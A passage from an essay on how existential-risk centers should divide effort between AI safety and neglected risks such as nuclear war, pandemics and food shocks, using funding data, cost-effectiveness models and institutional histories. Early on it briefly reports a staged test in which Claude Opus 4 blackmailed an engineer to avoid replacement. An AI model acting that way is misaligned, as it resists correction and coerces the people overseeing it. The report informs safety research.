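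Two things weaken this argument. First, AI systems may do much of the safety research themselves just before the deadline. That would greatly increase the total amount of research and make ordinary research today worth less, unless today's research improves how people use those systems. Second, a short deadline lowers the value of slow work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded three years before its first postdoctoral researchers arrived, and a center that took as long to start an AI project now would finish hiring in late 2029. 80,000 Hours advises organizations with short timelines to choose work that pays off sooner, but a university would find that hard to do.

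### Can more be done about it?

The third claim is about f, the fraction of the danger that a doubling of resources removes. As Baum observed in 2024, language models were arguably the first real AI systems to make people worry about a takeover. Researchers can now run experiments on such systems, whereas earlier they had to reason about machines that didn't exist. In one staged test that 80,000 Hours describes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 found emails suggesting that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and resorted to blackmail in 90% of cases. Researchers still disagree about why models do this, but they can vary the test and see what changes the behavior.

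Nobody has measured how much f has risen. 80,000 Hours says that progress is much harder to recognize in AI safety than in global health or pandemic prevention, and that people disagree radically about what to do. The best available estimate is Ord's 2014 guess that specific research might have been worth less than a tenth as much then as it would be later. If he was right and that later time has come, f has risen at least tenfold for that kind of research.

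Even on the first planner's figures, the next dollar would then be worth about 90% of what it was in 2017. Total work before the deadline is 22 times what that planner expected, but a doubling of p and a tenfold rise in f would multiply the weight on AI by 20. All three numbers are uncertain, but none is unreasonable. The critic is right that a higher probability alone can't make up for the growth in funding since 2017. Once the deadline and the better opportunities are included, though, premise 4 could easily be false for research on current systems. It is more likely to be true of the general, slow work on AI that a center could have done just as well ten years ago.

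New policy choices can raise f even more sharply, though only for a short time. Ord dates the change to October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. By the end of 2023, President Biden had signed an order on the safety of frontier AI, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration at Bletchley. Suppose legislators will decide this year how AI companies must report accidents, and their law will last twenty years. A month spent advising them could improve twenty years of reporting. The same work two years later might achieve nothing until somebody proposed an amendment. A hundred other AI safety researchers would barely reduce the value of that advice unless they were advising the same legislators.

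The experts who rated the 24 AI risks also thought policy could make a real difference. They estimated that if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures, only five risks would still have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the same study, lists dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralization among those five. The measures would therefore help least with the risks closest to the centers' concerns. The study also compares everybody acting with nobody acting, so it is little help in estimating what one more adviser can achieve.

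Baum has come to doubt the usual way experts like him try to influence policy, which is to give politically neutral advice directly to officials. This leaves out ordinary citizens and builds no political strength for the times when officials go wrong. He thinks organized citizens have done better, and points to the campaigns for nuclear arms control in the 1980s and the recent opposition to data centers. If he is right, the example of the accident law overstates the value of a policy window to a center that only writes reports for officials.

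### Effective altruists who fear a single cause

Arguments about deadlines and opportunities go out of date quickly, so they need repeated checking. Some effective altruists worry that this checking has stopped. MacAskill, who favors a strong emphasis on AI, wrote in his 2025 essay that very few people were still trying to identify which new areas deserved attention, because most were busy with the problems they had already chosen.

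80,000 Hours drew much of the criticism because it had introduced many people to the practice of comparing causes. In the forum post *80 000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a self-described newcomer wrote that the change might be justified but objected to the lack of transparency and outside input. The newcomer said that roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would now be about AGI. Another critic complained that the organization was in effect declaring the analysis finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people and organizations have always needed some intermediate goal on the way to doing the most good.

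Nobody can constantly compare every cause, but an intermediate goal is only useful while it still leads to the final one. An organization that has hired, trained and raised money for one cause will find it hard to notice when working on that cause no longer serves its final goal. A commenter called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours publicly commit to returning to a broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. In its original announcement, 80,000 Hours promised to look out for signs that the strategy was going wrong, but it set no such thresholds.

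Investment is not falling at present, as Anthropic's share sale shows. A commitment of this kind would still be useful, because the case for focusing on AI now depends so heavily on timing. MacAskill plans to keep his own focus for about five years and then reassess it. He notes that if AI better than humans has not arrived within ten years, despite all the money going into it, its chance of arriving in any later year will drop considerably, because investment cannot keep growing so fast. The deadline argument would then be much weaker, but the field might still have its money and staff.

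Even if the centers agree that AI comes first today, the worry about focusing on a single cause is a reason to keep comparing risks. 80,000 Hours made research on careers outside AI scarcer when it stopped doing it. An existential-risk center is one of the few places where specialists in AI, biology and nuclear weapons can still question one another's estimates.

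## How neglected the other catastrophic risks are

Premise 5 begins with the claim that other catastrophic risks remain neglected. Whether they look neglected depends on which spending one counts. Governments spend enormous sums on nuclear weapons, infectious disease and agriculture, but very little of this prepares anyone for the outcomes that most concern an existential-risk center, such as years without normal harvests or an engineered pandemic that kills most of humanity.

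### Nuclear war after the MacArthur Foundation

The US government spends about $63 billion a year on nuclear matters, according to Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*. Most of this pays for weapons capabilities, which may deter a war or help cause one. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, cite a 2021 budget of $2 billion for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Private donors gave think tanks, universities and campaigners an average of about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020.

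The MacArthur Foundation, one of the largest of these donors, decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. It announced the decision in February 2021 and left in 2023, when its last grants ended (*$21 Million to Support a Stronger More Diverse Nuclear Field*). The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* reports grants of $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year, and a final $30 million from 2021 to 2023.

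Estimates vary on how much funding the field lost when MacArthur left. Ord says MacArthur had supplied about 45% of all funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction. According to Giving What We Can's *Longview Philanthropy*, Longview, which runs its own nuclear fund, says the exit halved the field's funding. Toma's averages imply that MacArthur gave about a third, and Toma expected Longview's new grants to replace much of that money, leaving a gap of about $5 million a year.

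Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of year. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists annual totals from a database of peace and security grants: $83.7 million in 2018, $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. MacArthur's average of $15 million would be 18% of the 2018 total but 45% of the 2020 total. Donations fell by two-thirds while MacArthur was still making grants, so its exit can't fully explain the decline.

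Other donors have since replaced some of the money. In April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York, now the largest private funder of nuclear security, started a consortium with Longview, two other groups and an anonymous donor. The members promised up to $10.2 million (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced*, 2025). In January 2026, the consortium awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects (*Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*). The same day, Carnegie announced 20 grants of its own, eight of which were its share of the consortium's awards (*$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded*, 2026). Counting those eight only once, the two announcements total about $10.7 million.

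The consortium received nearly 500 applications and funded about 2.4% of them. If the rejected applicants asked for as much as the winners received, about $450,000 each, the consortium turned down more than $200 million in requests. Many of the rejected proposals may have been weak, but nuclear researchers clearly want to do more work than donors will pay for.

Most of the January grants support work on preventing a nuclear war or stopping one from escalating. Only two deal mainly with the effects of such a war: $491,000 for a University of Wisconsin–Madison model of its consequences, and $300,000 for Dartmouth College to train scholars to model the weapons' impact. Those two make up about 7% of the money, and none of the grants is for feeding survivors.

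MacArthur Foundation's reason for leaving nuclear funding should worry anyone who wants to take its place. Its evaluators found in 2020 that its grantees had significantly reduced nuclear risk, partly by keeping talks between governments open. But they saw no "line-of-sight" to the foundation's goals, which included an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. Toma credits nuclear experts with contributing to the Iran nuclear deal and to New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals. But MacArthur later called the Iran deal moribund, and New START was due to expire in February 2026 and could not be extended. Donors may conclude that this work achieves little that lasts, or that its gains need constant defense. A later evaluation of the final grants lends some support to the second conclusion, because it found that MacArthur had ended the program at a sensitive moment.

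The foundation has since turned to AI. It started a program called AI Opportunity in 2025, two years after its nuclear program closed, according to MacArthur Foundation's *New Work*. *Humanity AI Commits 500 Million to Build a People Centered Future* describes a $500 million commitment from a coalition of donors that includes the foundation. The coalition focuses on who builds AI and who benefits from it, so little of the money may count as AI safety funding. Still, the commitment is more than ten times what private donors gave to nuclear issues in an average year.

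### Pandemics

Pandemic prevention receives about $1 billion a year from philanthropy, according to 80,000 Hours, and total spending aimed at worst-case pandemics is probably under $10 billion. Climate change receives far more, with $6–10 billion a year from philanthropy and about $1.6 trillion from all sources. But the $1 billion that philanthropy gives to pandemic prevention is about as much as Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. On these figures, a critic of the centers can call pandemics neglected compared with climate change, but not compared with AI.

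Ord found that COVID-19 did not bring the burst of panic spending on defense against future pandemics that specialists had predicted. Spending was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. The specialists had expected neglect to follow the burst, and had planned to protect the money once memories faded.

Spending on worst-case pandemics is hard to separate from ordinary health spending because some of the best defenses against them also work against ordinary diseases. Ord favors sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, which can reveal an unknown virus, and cleaning indoor air with filters or germ-killing ultraviolet light. Neither requires knowing the pathogen in advance, so both could help against an engineered one. A school that installs better filters to reduce flu also makes a catastrophic outbreak a little less likely, though nobody would count its spending as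 work on existential risk. Other health spending, such as on a vaccine for one familiar disease, may do nothing against a new one.

### Food, volcanoes and asteroids

A nuclear war, a very large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could ruin harvests by blocking sunlight. Denkenberger and colleagues write that smoke from cities burned in a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could do this for five to ten years. The world stores only about half a year's food. They cite an estimate that about 90% of the people who survived the war itself would die if the sun were blocked for five years and trade continued but nobody migrated or sent aid.

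Eruptions and impacts on this scale are less likely than nuclear war. Smaller shocks are more likely, such as simultaneous crop failures on several continents or an eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. Governments already work on asteroids. In 2022, NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Nobody can stop an eruption, so people can only prepare for its effects. Volcanoes also get less attention than asteroids. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) includes asteroids among its five major risks, but not volcanoes.

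The gap between general and worst-case spending is widest for food. The world spent $47 billion on agricultural research in 2016. By 2022, people had spent the equivalent of less than $1 million preparing foods that depend little on sunlight, which Denkenberger and colleagues call resilient foods. These include mushrooms, seaweed, sugar made from plant fiber, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Nearly all of the effort came from one nonprofit, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), mostly as volunteers' time. Others had spent possibly tens of millions of dollars developing some of the same foods, but not for use in a catastrophe.

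The obvious alternative, storing five to ten years' worth of food for everyone, would be very expensive. Buying that much food quickly would also raise prices and leave millions more people malnourished.

### Resilient foods compared with AI safety

Denkenberger and colleagues compared resilient foods with AI safety by estimating how much of humanity's long-term potential a dollar spent on each would save. They used a Monte Carlo model, which repeated the calculation 32,000 times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges. One version of the model used a survey of researchers who study global catastrophic risk, together with Denkenberger's own estimates. The other used estimates by Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI.

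| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research and planning | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | about 75 |
| Yearly chance of a US–Russia nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Loss of humanity's potential from such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the preparations would prevent | 30% | 20% |

Multiplying the last four rows gives a rough idea of the result. In the survey version,

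0.006 × 20 × 0.42 × 0.30 ≈ 1.5%

of humanity's potential for $80 million. Sandberg's figures give about 0.5% for $40 million, so the two versions come close to agreeing on the value of a dollar. The full model also covers shocks that remove about a tenth of the world's food. It subtracts a little because leaders who know that people could still eat might build larger arsenals.

The AI estimate assumes roughly a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity's potential within a century. It also assumes that about 500 safety researchers will be working by the time dangerous systems arrive, each costing $6 million over a career, for a total of $3 billion. Doubling their work is assumed to prevent 3% of the bad outcomes, and hiring one researcher now is assumed to eventually add 2.3 people to the field, including the recruit. On these assumptions, an extra $6 million would save about 0.001% of humanity's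 potential.

The table shows the good done per dollar spent on resilient foods as a multiple of the good done per dollar spent on AI safety. The figures in brackets are the modeled probabilities that resilient foods are the better use of the money.

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
| Average over $100 million | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
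| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 (84%) | 4 (93%) |

The advantage shrinks so much because returns are logarithmic. Less than $1 million has been spent so far, so the first few million would multiply the field's resources several times over, while the last few million would add only a few percent.

The authors tested the result by setting inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. It took three such changes to reverse the result for the next dollar in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. But they changed only the inputs for food, not those for AI safety.

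Both versions rest on very few opinions. Only eight of the 32 researchers asked answered the survey, including two of the paper's authors, and four of the responses came from people affiliated with ALLFED. Sandberg's version is one author's judgment, although he made it without seeing the survey version's inputs. All four authors were associated with research on resilient foods, and two had also published on AI safety.

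Three evaluators scored the paper 40, 80 and 65 out of 100 in The Unjournal's *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, a set of public reviews with the authors' reply. The harshest evaluator thought it absurd on its face that about $86 million could prevent about 40% of the harm from a full-scale nuclear war. To this evaluator, the estimate seemed to leave out the costs of spreading the knowledge and supplying raw materials, and to assume that food distribution would survive. The authors agreed that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it.

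The same evaluator questioned the result for the value of the next dollar. If $86 million buys a working food system and any smaller sum buys nothing, the first dollar has no value by itself. The authors replied that early research and planning are cheap and make success more likely. That seems right for some steps, such as making sure governments know which foods to try, but less so for building a pilot factory.

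The evaluator also objected that the paper never compared either kind of spending with doing nothing. Resilient foods could look good merely because AI safety looked bad in the model. The authors said they had chosen AI safety as the comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk. They wanted to attract money to resilient foods, not take it from AI safety.

### Bringing the comparison up to date

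The paper put AI safety funding at about $10 million a year, which is less than 1% of what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026. Its allowance for future growth was more realistic but still too low. Its range for the eventual number of researchers topped out at 1,000, and McAleese counted 1,100 workers in 2025. If total spending reaches $10 billion by 2031 instead of $3 billion, then with logarithmic returns an extra dollar for AI safety would be worth only 30% as much as the paper assumed.

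Other assumptions are also outdated, and updating them favors work on AI safety. According to the paper, preparations for food disasters lose their value once AGI arrives, because AGI would either destroy humanity or bring much better technology. If it arrives in 2033, the median date among the leaders at the 2026 summit, the preparations will be useful for only seven years. Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk is also about twice the paper's, and AI safety research may now be ten times as productive as it was. The next table applies these changes in turn by rescaling the published averages, which is much cruder than rerunning the model.

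| Assumptions | Survey: next dollar | Survey: 100 millionth | Sandberg: next dollar | Sandberg: 100 millionth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 400 | 6 | 100 | 4 |
| $10 billion spent on AI safety | 1,300 | 20 | 330 | 13 |
| AGI also arrives in 2033 | 470 | 7 | 31 | 1.2 |
| AI risk is also twice as high | 230 | 3.5 | 16 | 0.6 |
| AI research is also ten times as productive | 23 | 0.35 | 1.6 | 0.06 |

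Even in the last row, a small amount of money does more good when spent on resilient foods. The case for spending $100 million is much weaker, because it holds only if AI research has become just slightly more productive or if the survey's high estimate of the damage from nuclear war is right. The figures for the next dollar also assume that the field has spent only about $1 million. If the total is now $10 million, they fall by a factor of ten.

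### How much more important must AI be?

The allocation rule can turn spending figures into a test of premise 5. The break-even ratio of the two weights, at which the next dollar does equal good on either risk, is the ratio of their funding:

a/b = A/B

If AI's weight divided by the other risk's weight is greater than this ratio, the next dollar does more good in AI safety. The table sets AI safety spending, A, at the $1 billion that Coefficient plans for 2026.

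| Spending counted for the other risk | Amount a year | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: private donors, 2021 | $27 million | 37 |
| Nuclear: private donors, 2014–2020 average | $47 million | 21 |
| Nuclear: the same average plus the US nonproliferation budget | about $2 billion | 0.5 |
| Pandemics: philanthropy | $1 billion | 1 |
| Pandemics: all worst-case spending | up to $10 billion | 0.1 or more |

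For private donations, AI must therefore be about 20 to 40 times as important and tractable as nuclear war, but only about as important and tractable as pandemics. Longview estimates that nuclear issues receive 0.005% of philanthropy, which would be $31 million of the $617 billion that Americans gave in 2025, for a similar ratio of 32. The rows that include government money are less fair to the critic because they omit government and company spending on AI safety. If that spending adds another $1 billion, both ratios double.

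The pandemic ratio is also uncertain because some of the $1 billion goes to outbreaks that could never threaten civilization. If only a tenth of the money addresses the worst pandemics, the break-even ratio rises to 10.

Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* put the existential risk from AI at 100 times that from nuclear war. If the two are equally tractable, the next philanthropic dollar does roughly three to five times as much good in AI safety as in nuclear work. The same estimates gave AI a threefold advantage over pandemics. On these figures, premise 5 fails for both risks, although the next dollar does more good in pandemic work than in AI safety if only a tenth of pandemic funding counts.

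The inputs to the resilient-foods study lead to the opposite conclusion for nuclear war. The study's yearly probabilities imply a 39–45% chance of a full-scale war over a century. Multiplying that chance by the loss such a war would cause gives an expected loss of about 3% of humanity's potential in Sandberg's version and 19% in the survey version, compared with Ord's 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe. If AI risk is 10%, AI is about 3.6 times as important as nuclear war in Sandberg's version and half as important in the survey version. Both ratios are far below the break-even ratio, so the next dollar should go to nuclear work.

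The two sides differ partly because Ord's figure covers only existential catastrophes, while the survey also counted partial losses, such as worse values after a war. They also disagree about how well humanity would recover. Ord gave nuclear war a low figure partly because he knew of no scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he expects the arsenals to grow. The survey's eight respondents thought that humanity would, on average, lose 42% of its future to a nuclear war. This disagreement changes the result by a factor of up to 190, far more than any reasonable revision of the funding figures would. A center could therefore tell donors more by studying whether societies recover from such collapses than by counting nuclear grants again.

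### Low budgets and large state programs

A risk may get little money because it deserves little. Under the allocation rule, with Ord's figures, nuclear war would get about 1% as much as AI safety. With AI safety at $1 billion, that is about $10 million, and private donors gave more than that even in 2021. Denkenberger and colleagues considered work on asteroids far less cost-effective than work on resilient foods, partly because large impacts are so rare. A risk may also deserve little money because it is hard to reduce. If MacArthur was right that its money could not achieve its nuclear goals, a low budget is weak evidence that more money would achieve them.

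Another problem is how much of the spending on large state programs to count. The $2 billion American nonproliferation budget pays for inspections and security that private donors could never provide, but it does little to prepare for a war between countries that already have the weapons. If each state dollar does 10% as much as a donor's dollar to prevent the worst outcomes, effective nuclear spending is $47 million + $200 million = $247 million, and the break-even ratio falls from 21 to 4. At 1%, the ratio is 15. MacArthur's departure also matters less if state money does similar work, since its $15 million a year was less than 1% of the nonproliferation budget.

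Governments also concentrate their spending on one kind of protection. Denkenberger and colleagues use a framework with three layers: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it spreads, and surviving it. A catastrophe becomes existential only if it gets through all three. The total risk is the product of its chances of getting through each layer, so halving any one of them halves the total. Most nuclear security money goes to prevention, so a donor may be able to reduce the total risk far more cheaply by improving survival, on which almost nobody has spent anything.

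Existing organizations are unlikely to fill this gap by themselves. Companies that make protein from gas sell it mainly as fish feed, and have little commercial reason to plan how their factories could make human food in a disaster. Denkenberger and colleagues write that national and international disaster agencies don't focus on global catastrophes. The critic therefore has a better case for particular neglected projects, such as those conversion plans, than for nuclear war or pandemics as a whole.

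## Comparative advantage and what the centers have done

Even if a risk is badly neglected, an existential-risk center may be the wrong organization to work on it. Premise 5 also includes the claim that the centers can do more good on the other risks. Whether they can depends on their comparative advantage, which is the work they can do while giving up the least other work. An organization can have a comparative advantage without being the best at anything.

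### A center that is worse at both kinds of work

The figures in this example are invented. In a year, a group of AI specialists can write 10 papers on AI or 4 cross-risk papers, which study how several risks affect one another. An existential-risk center can write 4 papers on AI or 3 cross-risk papers.

| Group | AI papers a year | Cross-risk papers a year | AI papers given up per cross-risk paper |
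|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 10 | 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Center | 4 | 3 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |

The specialists are more productive at both AI and cross-risk papers. But they give up 2.5 AI papers for each cross-risk paper they write, while the center gives up only 1.33, so the center has the comparative advantage in cross-risk work.

If each group spends half the year on each kind of paper, together they write 7 AI papers and 3.5 cross-risk papers. Suppose instead that the center spends the whole year on cross-risk papers and writes 3. The specialists can write the other half paper in an eighth of a year and spend the rest of their time on AI, where they write 8.75 papers. That is 1.75 more AI papers than before, with the same number of cross-risk papers.

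This shows how to divide the work if people want both kinds of paper, but not how much of each they should want. Let v be the number of AI papers that do as much good as one cross-risk paper. In a year, the center can write 4 AI papers or 3 cross-risk papers, which do as much good as 3v AI papers, so it should choose cross-risk work if v is above 1.33. The specialists should do so only if v is above 2.5. Comparative advantage therefore determines who does what only when v is between 1.33 and 2.5. Both groups should work on AI if v is below that range and on cross-risk papers if it is above.

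Crowding affects the choice by changing v. By McAleese's count, the number of people working on AI safety grew about 2.75-fold between 2022 and 2025. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changed, v grew by the same factor, for example from 0.6 to 1.65. In that example, the center should have switched to cross-risk work while the specialists stayed with AI. But if AI had also become twice as dangerous, v would have risen only to about 0.83, and the center should have stayed with AI too. A critic who shows that the centers have a comparative advantage outside AI must therefore still defend premises 3 and 4.

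The same calculation applies to each member of a center's staff. An undated staff list, CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, includes an assistant professor who works on health security, the leader of a food security project, and the director of an AI program. The health and food security specialists would give up little by staying out of AI, whether or not the AI director should keep working on it.

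### Strengths and weaknesses

The centers' best claim to a comparative advantage is in questions that involve more than one risk, which specialists in a single risk have little reason to ask. Baum, for example, examined in a 2019 paper whether a program to deflect asteroids with nuclear explosives would reduce the risk of a collision more than it increased the risk of war. A 2013 paper was about cooling the planet by putting particles in the stratosphere. If a war or pandemic stopped people from replacing the particles, temperatures could rise quickly and cause a second catastrophe.

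University centers can also teach. At Cambridge, CSER launched a one-year master's degree in global risk and resilience in 2025. Feder reports that its first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics. They graduated in July 2026 and have been moving into finance, the civil service and think tanks, among other fields. At the University of Chicago, more than 100 students have taken part in XLab's summer program.

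CSER will take its first PhD students in fall 2027. The University of Cambridge expects full-time students to take three or four years, so the first should finish in 2030 or 2031. That is only two or three years before the median date for AGI among the leaders at the 2026 summit. A PhD is therefore a slow way to train AI safety researchers, and it makes more sense for risks without a deadline or if AGI takes longer than expected.

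The centers' weaknesses matter most in technical AI research. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, points out that new staff at FHI had to fit into Oxford's pay structure even when donors were generous. Some AI safety employers now offer starting pay of around $1 million a year. The centers also lack the computing power and access to models that METR and Redwood Research needed to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Low pay makes it harder to hire anyone, but a historian of arms control doesn't need large amounts of computing power. A center therefore gives up less by leaving technical AI research than by leaving AI policy.

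Slow administration holds back work on every risk. According to Sandberg, getting one small grant into FHI's account took reading and writing 308 emails after the funder and the university had approved it, and FHI staff jokingly made that amount of work a unit called "the Oxford". FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million that Open Philanthropy granted it in 2018, because the Faculty of Philosophy had little capacity for hiring and later froze hiring. FHI was supposed to combine disciplines, but it found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty.

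### The case for studying risks together

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war, climate change and AI, joined CSER as director in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. In an interview with Feder, she defended studying several risks at once on the grounds that their effects "spill over". A volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all cause food shortages, and the same preparations can help with all three.

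Specialists might undervalue such preparations. Suppose a food plan does 0.6 units of good by preparing for nuclear winter, 0.3 by preparing for eruptions and 0.3 by preparing for climate shocks, while specialists in each risk can do 1 unit of good by spending the same money on something else. If they count only the benefits for their own risk, they will all reject the food plan, although it does 1.2 units of good in total. Somebody has to be responsible for adding up the benefits, and a center with a broad mandate is well placed to do it.

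Amadae's argument supports keeping a broad mandate, but it gives little help in deciding how much of the effort should go to AI, because food shortages link the other risks to one another more than to AI. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Our Research* lists three centers at Cambridge: CSER, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Centre for Human-Inspired AI. The other two both work on AI, so CSER could leave some AI research to them, spend more time on other risks and still have AI specialists to consult.

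CSER has recently done prominent work on nuclear weapons. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* reports that in 2026 Amadae and colleagues at Cambridge and the University of Helsinki published a free online textbook and course. Amadae explained that the danger of nuclear war was growing again but that a generation of arms control experts had "passed on". CSER has also taken part in role-playing exercises with military leaders to show them how easily their decisions can increase the risk of conflict. Amadae was struck by how easy it was to persuade the participants to buy more types of weapons. Other CSER researchers have worked inside government agencies, advising officials on arms control and online regulation. One researcher developed a bond index to help large investors avoid companies in fossil fuels or AI.

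These projects show that CSER can do useful work outside AI, but not how much good each one does. In the comments on *A primer and some reflections on recent CSER work*, a talk by a CSER researcher, a reader named Nuño guessed that the most valuable work described in the talk was worth at least 100 times as much as the least valuable, and called some parts of CSER "essentially dead weight". The speaker had no firm view on the ranking and warned that some projects might look better only because the talk covered them in more detail. If Nuño was even roughly right, CSER could gain far more by dropping its weakest projects than by moving an average researcher from one risk to another.

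In making his case for studying risks together, Holz told Feder that people who worry about AI are generally worried about "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command and control, infrastructure, cyberattacks or disinformation. He thinks that understanding these threats requires studying how they connect. His students also dislike being told to work on only one threat.

A center doesn't always have to choose between working on AI and working on nuclear war, because research on nuclear command covers both. Amadae notes that leaders may have only about 15 minutes to make a nuclear decision and might rely on AI systems, some of which tend to favor rapid escalation. Someone who studies this needs to know how the AI systems behave, how officers receive warnings, and who can authorize a launch.

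Work on "AI plus something else" covers less of the danger from AI systems with goals of their own. Such a system might use cyberattacks or an engineered disease, and experts on those threats could help limit the damage. But preventing a system from developing dangerous goals is a problem for AI researchers. XLab doesn't restrict its work to combined threats. Its summer fellows have studied deception by AI agents, the climate effects of nuclear winter, and the detection of pandemics through wastewater, and it has a student group devoted to AI safety.

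Holz's position gives a center a good reason to keep some people who understand AI, but it doesn't justify giving AI most of its budget. Other organizations can also study AI together with other risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) announced an 18-month project, funded by the Future of Life Institute, on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biological engineering, military autonomy and cybersecurity.

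Luby's work at Stanford shows how a scholar can contribute to a single neglected problem. He is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farms, and he hopes that if it becomes efficient and profitable, people could expand production in a food shortage. The protein is close to one of the resilient foods that Denkenberger and colleagues recommend. The project needs engineering skill more than it needs a center with a broad mandate.

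### GCRI's shrinking team

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has tried hardest to specialize in cross-risk work, and it has struggled to survive. Its core team once had five members, but only Baum remained after Tony Barrett left in late 2024 for a job at the US Department of Homeland Security. In GCRI's report for that year, Baum partly blamed a "siloed environment" in which people were more interested in work on specific risks. But he took full responsibility for GCRI's small size and wrote that it could have done a lot differently.

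GCRI considered disbanding, but Baum still saw a need for an independent institute that works across the risks. He warned that working on each risk in isolation can even do harm.

GCRI's decline is evidence that cross-risk work is neglected, but also that few people will pay for it. One small organization's decline isn't enough to tell which matters more, especially since its director says he should have managed it differently.

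Since then, Baum has worked mostly on the political conditions that affect every risk. Between April 2025 and July 2026, he published seven articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk, covering subjects such as corruption, government procedure and political organizing. He says the 2024 US election and the Trump administration made him fear for American democracy and for the country's safety from catastrophe. His research convinced him that many of the problems began around the 1970s, when American political culture started to become more individualistic and more accepting of inequality.

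GCRI also held a symposium on world peace in March 2026. In August, Baum and four co-authors with backgrounds in military affairs and international security published a report on how armed forces affect catastrophic risk through war, technology research, environmental damage and disaster response. Baum has also kept writing about AI, publishing one commentary in April 2025 and two in 2026. His choices are close to what the critic recommends, because AI is one of several subjects he covers and he studies it partly through its connections to politics and security.

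Work on democracy less clearly fits GCRI's comparative advantage. Political science already has many experts on the subject, and Baum had to learn their research. His contribution is to connect their findings to catastrophic risk, which few of them study. The militaries report was perhaps a better use of GCRI's experience, because Baum knew the risks and his co-authors knew the armed forces.

### Why FHI closed

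AI safety was growing quickly when the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in April 2024, but none of the published explanations involves crowding in the field. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close the institute.

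Former staff blame both sides. The people Ough interviewed believed the university had designed the freezes to throttle their work. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI before he ran CSER, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In his August 2021 resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt criticized Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes that FHI didn't invest enough in university politics.

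FHI and the faculty also wanted different things. Niel Bowerman, a former FHI assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. The Global Priorities Institute, another young Oxford institute that studied big questions, outlasted FHI in the same faculty. Ough describes it as less eccentric and easier for other academics to understand.

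The damage grew in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he had made racist claims about intelligence. The university suspended him during an investigation, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with its decision to close FHI.

The closing statement says that AI labs, government agencies, nonprofits and specialized centers now work on topics that once struggled to survive in a single department. This fits FHI's ideal of starting a field and then moving on. But the AI governance team, the institute's most successful departure, became independent in 2021 for a different reason. Sandberg writes that the team, now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left to escape the faculty's restrictions. In its *Annual Report 2025*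 (2026), GovAI calls 2025 its most productive research year yet and expects demand for its work to keep growing.

FHI once gave up a topic because it didn't suit the institute. The reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI to study whether insurers who all used the same disaster models might all make the same mistakes. The work was useful and led to a scoring system in 2015, but Sandberg says it wasn't "a natural fit". Another group at Oxford later took over the work.

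FHI's closure is therefore little evidence for or against its focus on AI. It does suggest that a university is a difficult place to run a center that wants to change subjects quickly and hire from many disciplines, and a center that moved to pandemics or food security would face the same problem.

### Organizations that have narrowed to AI

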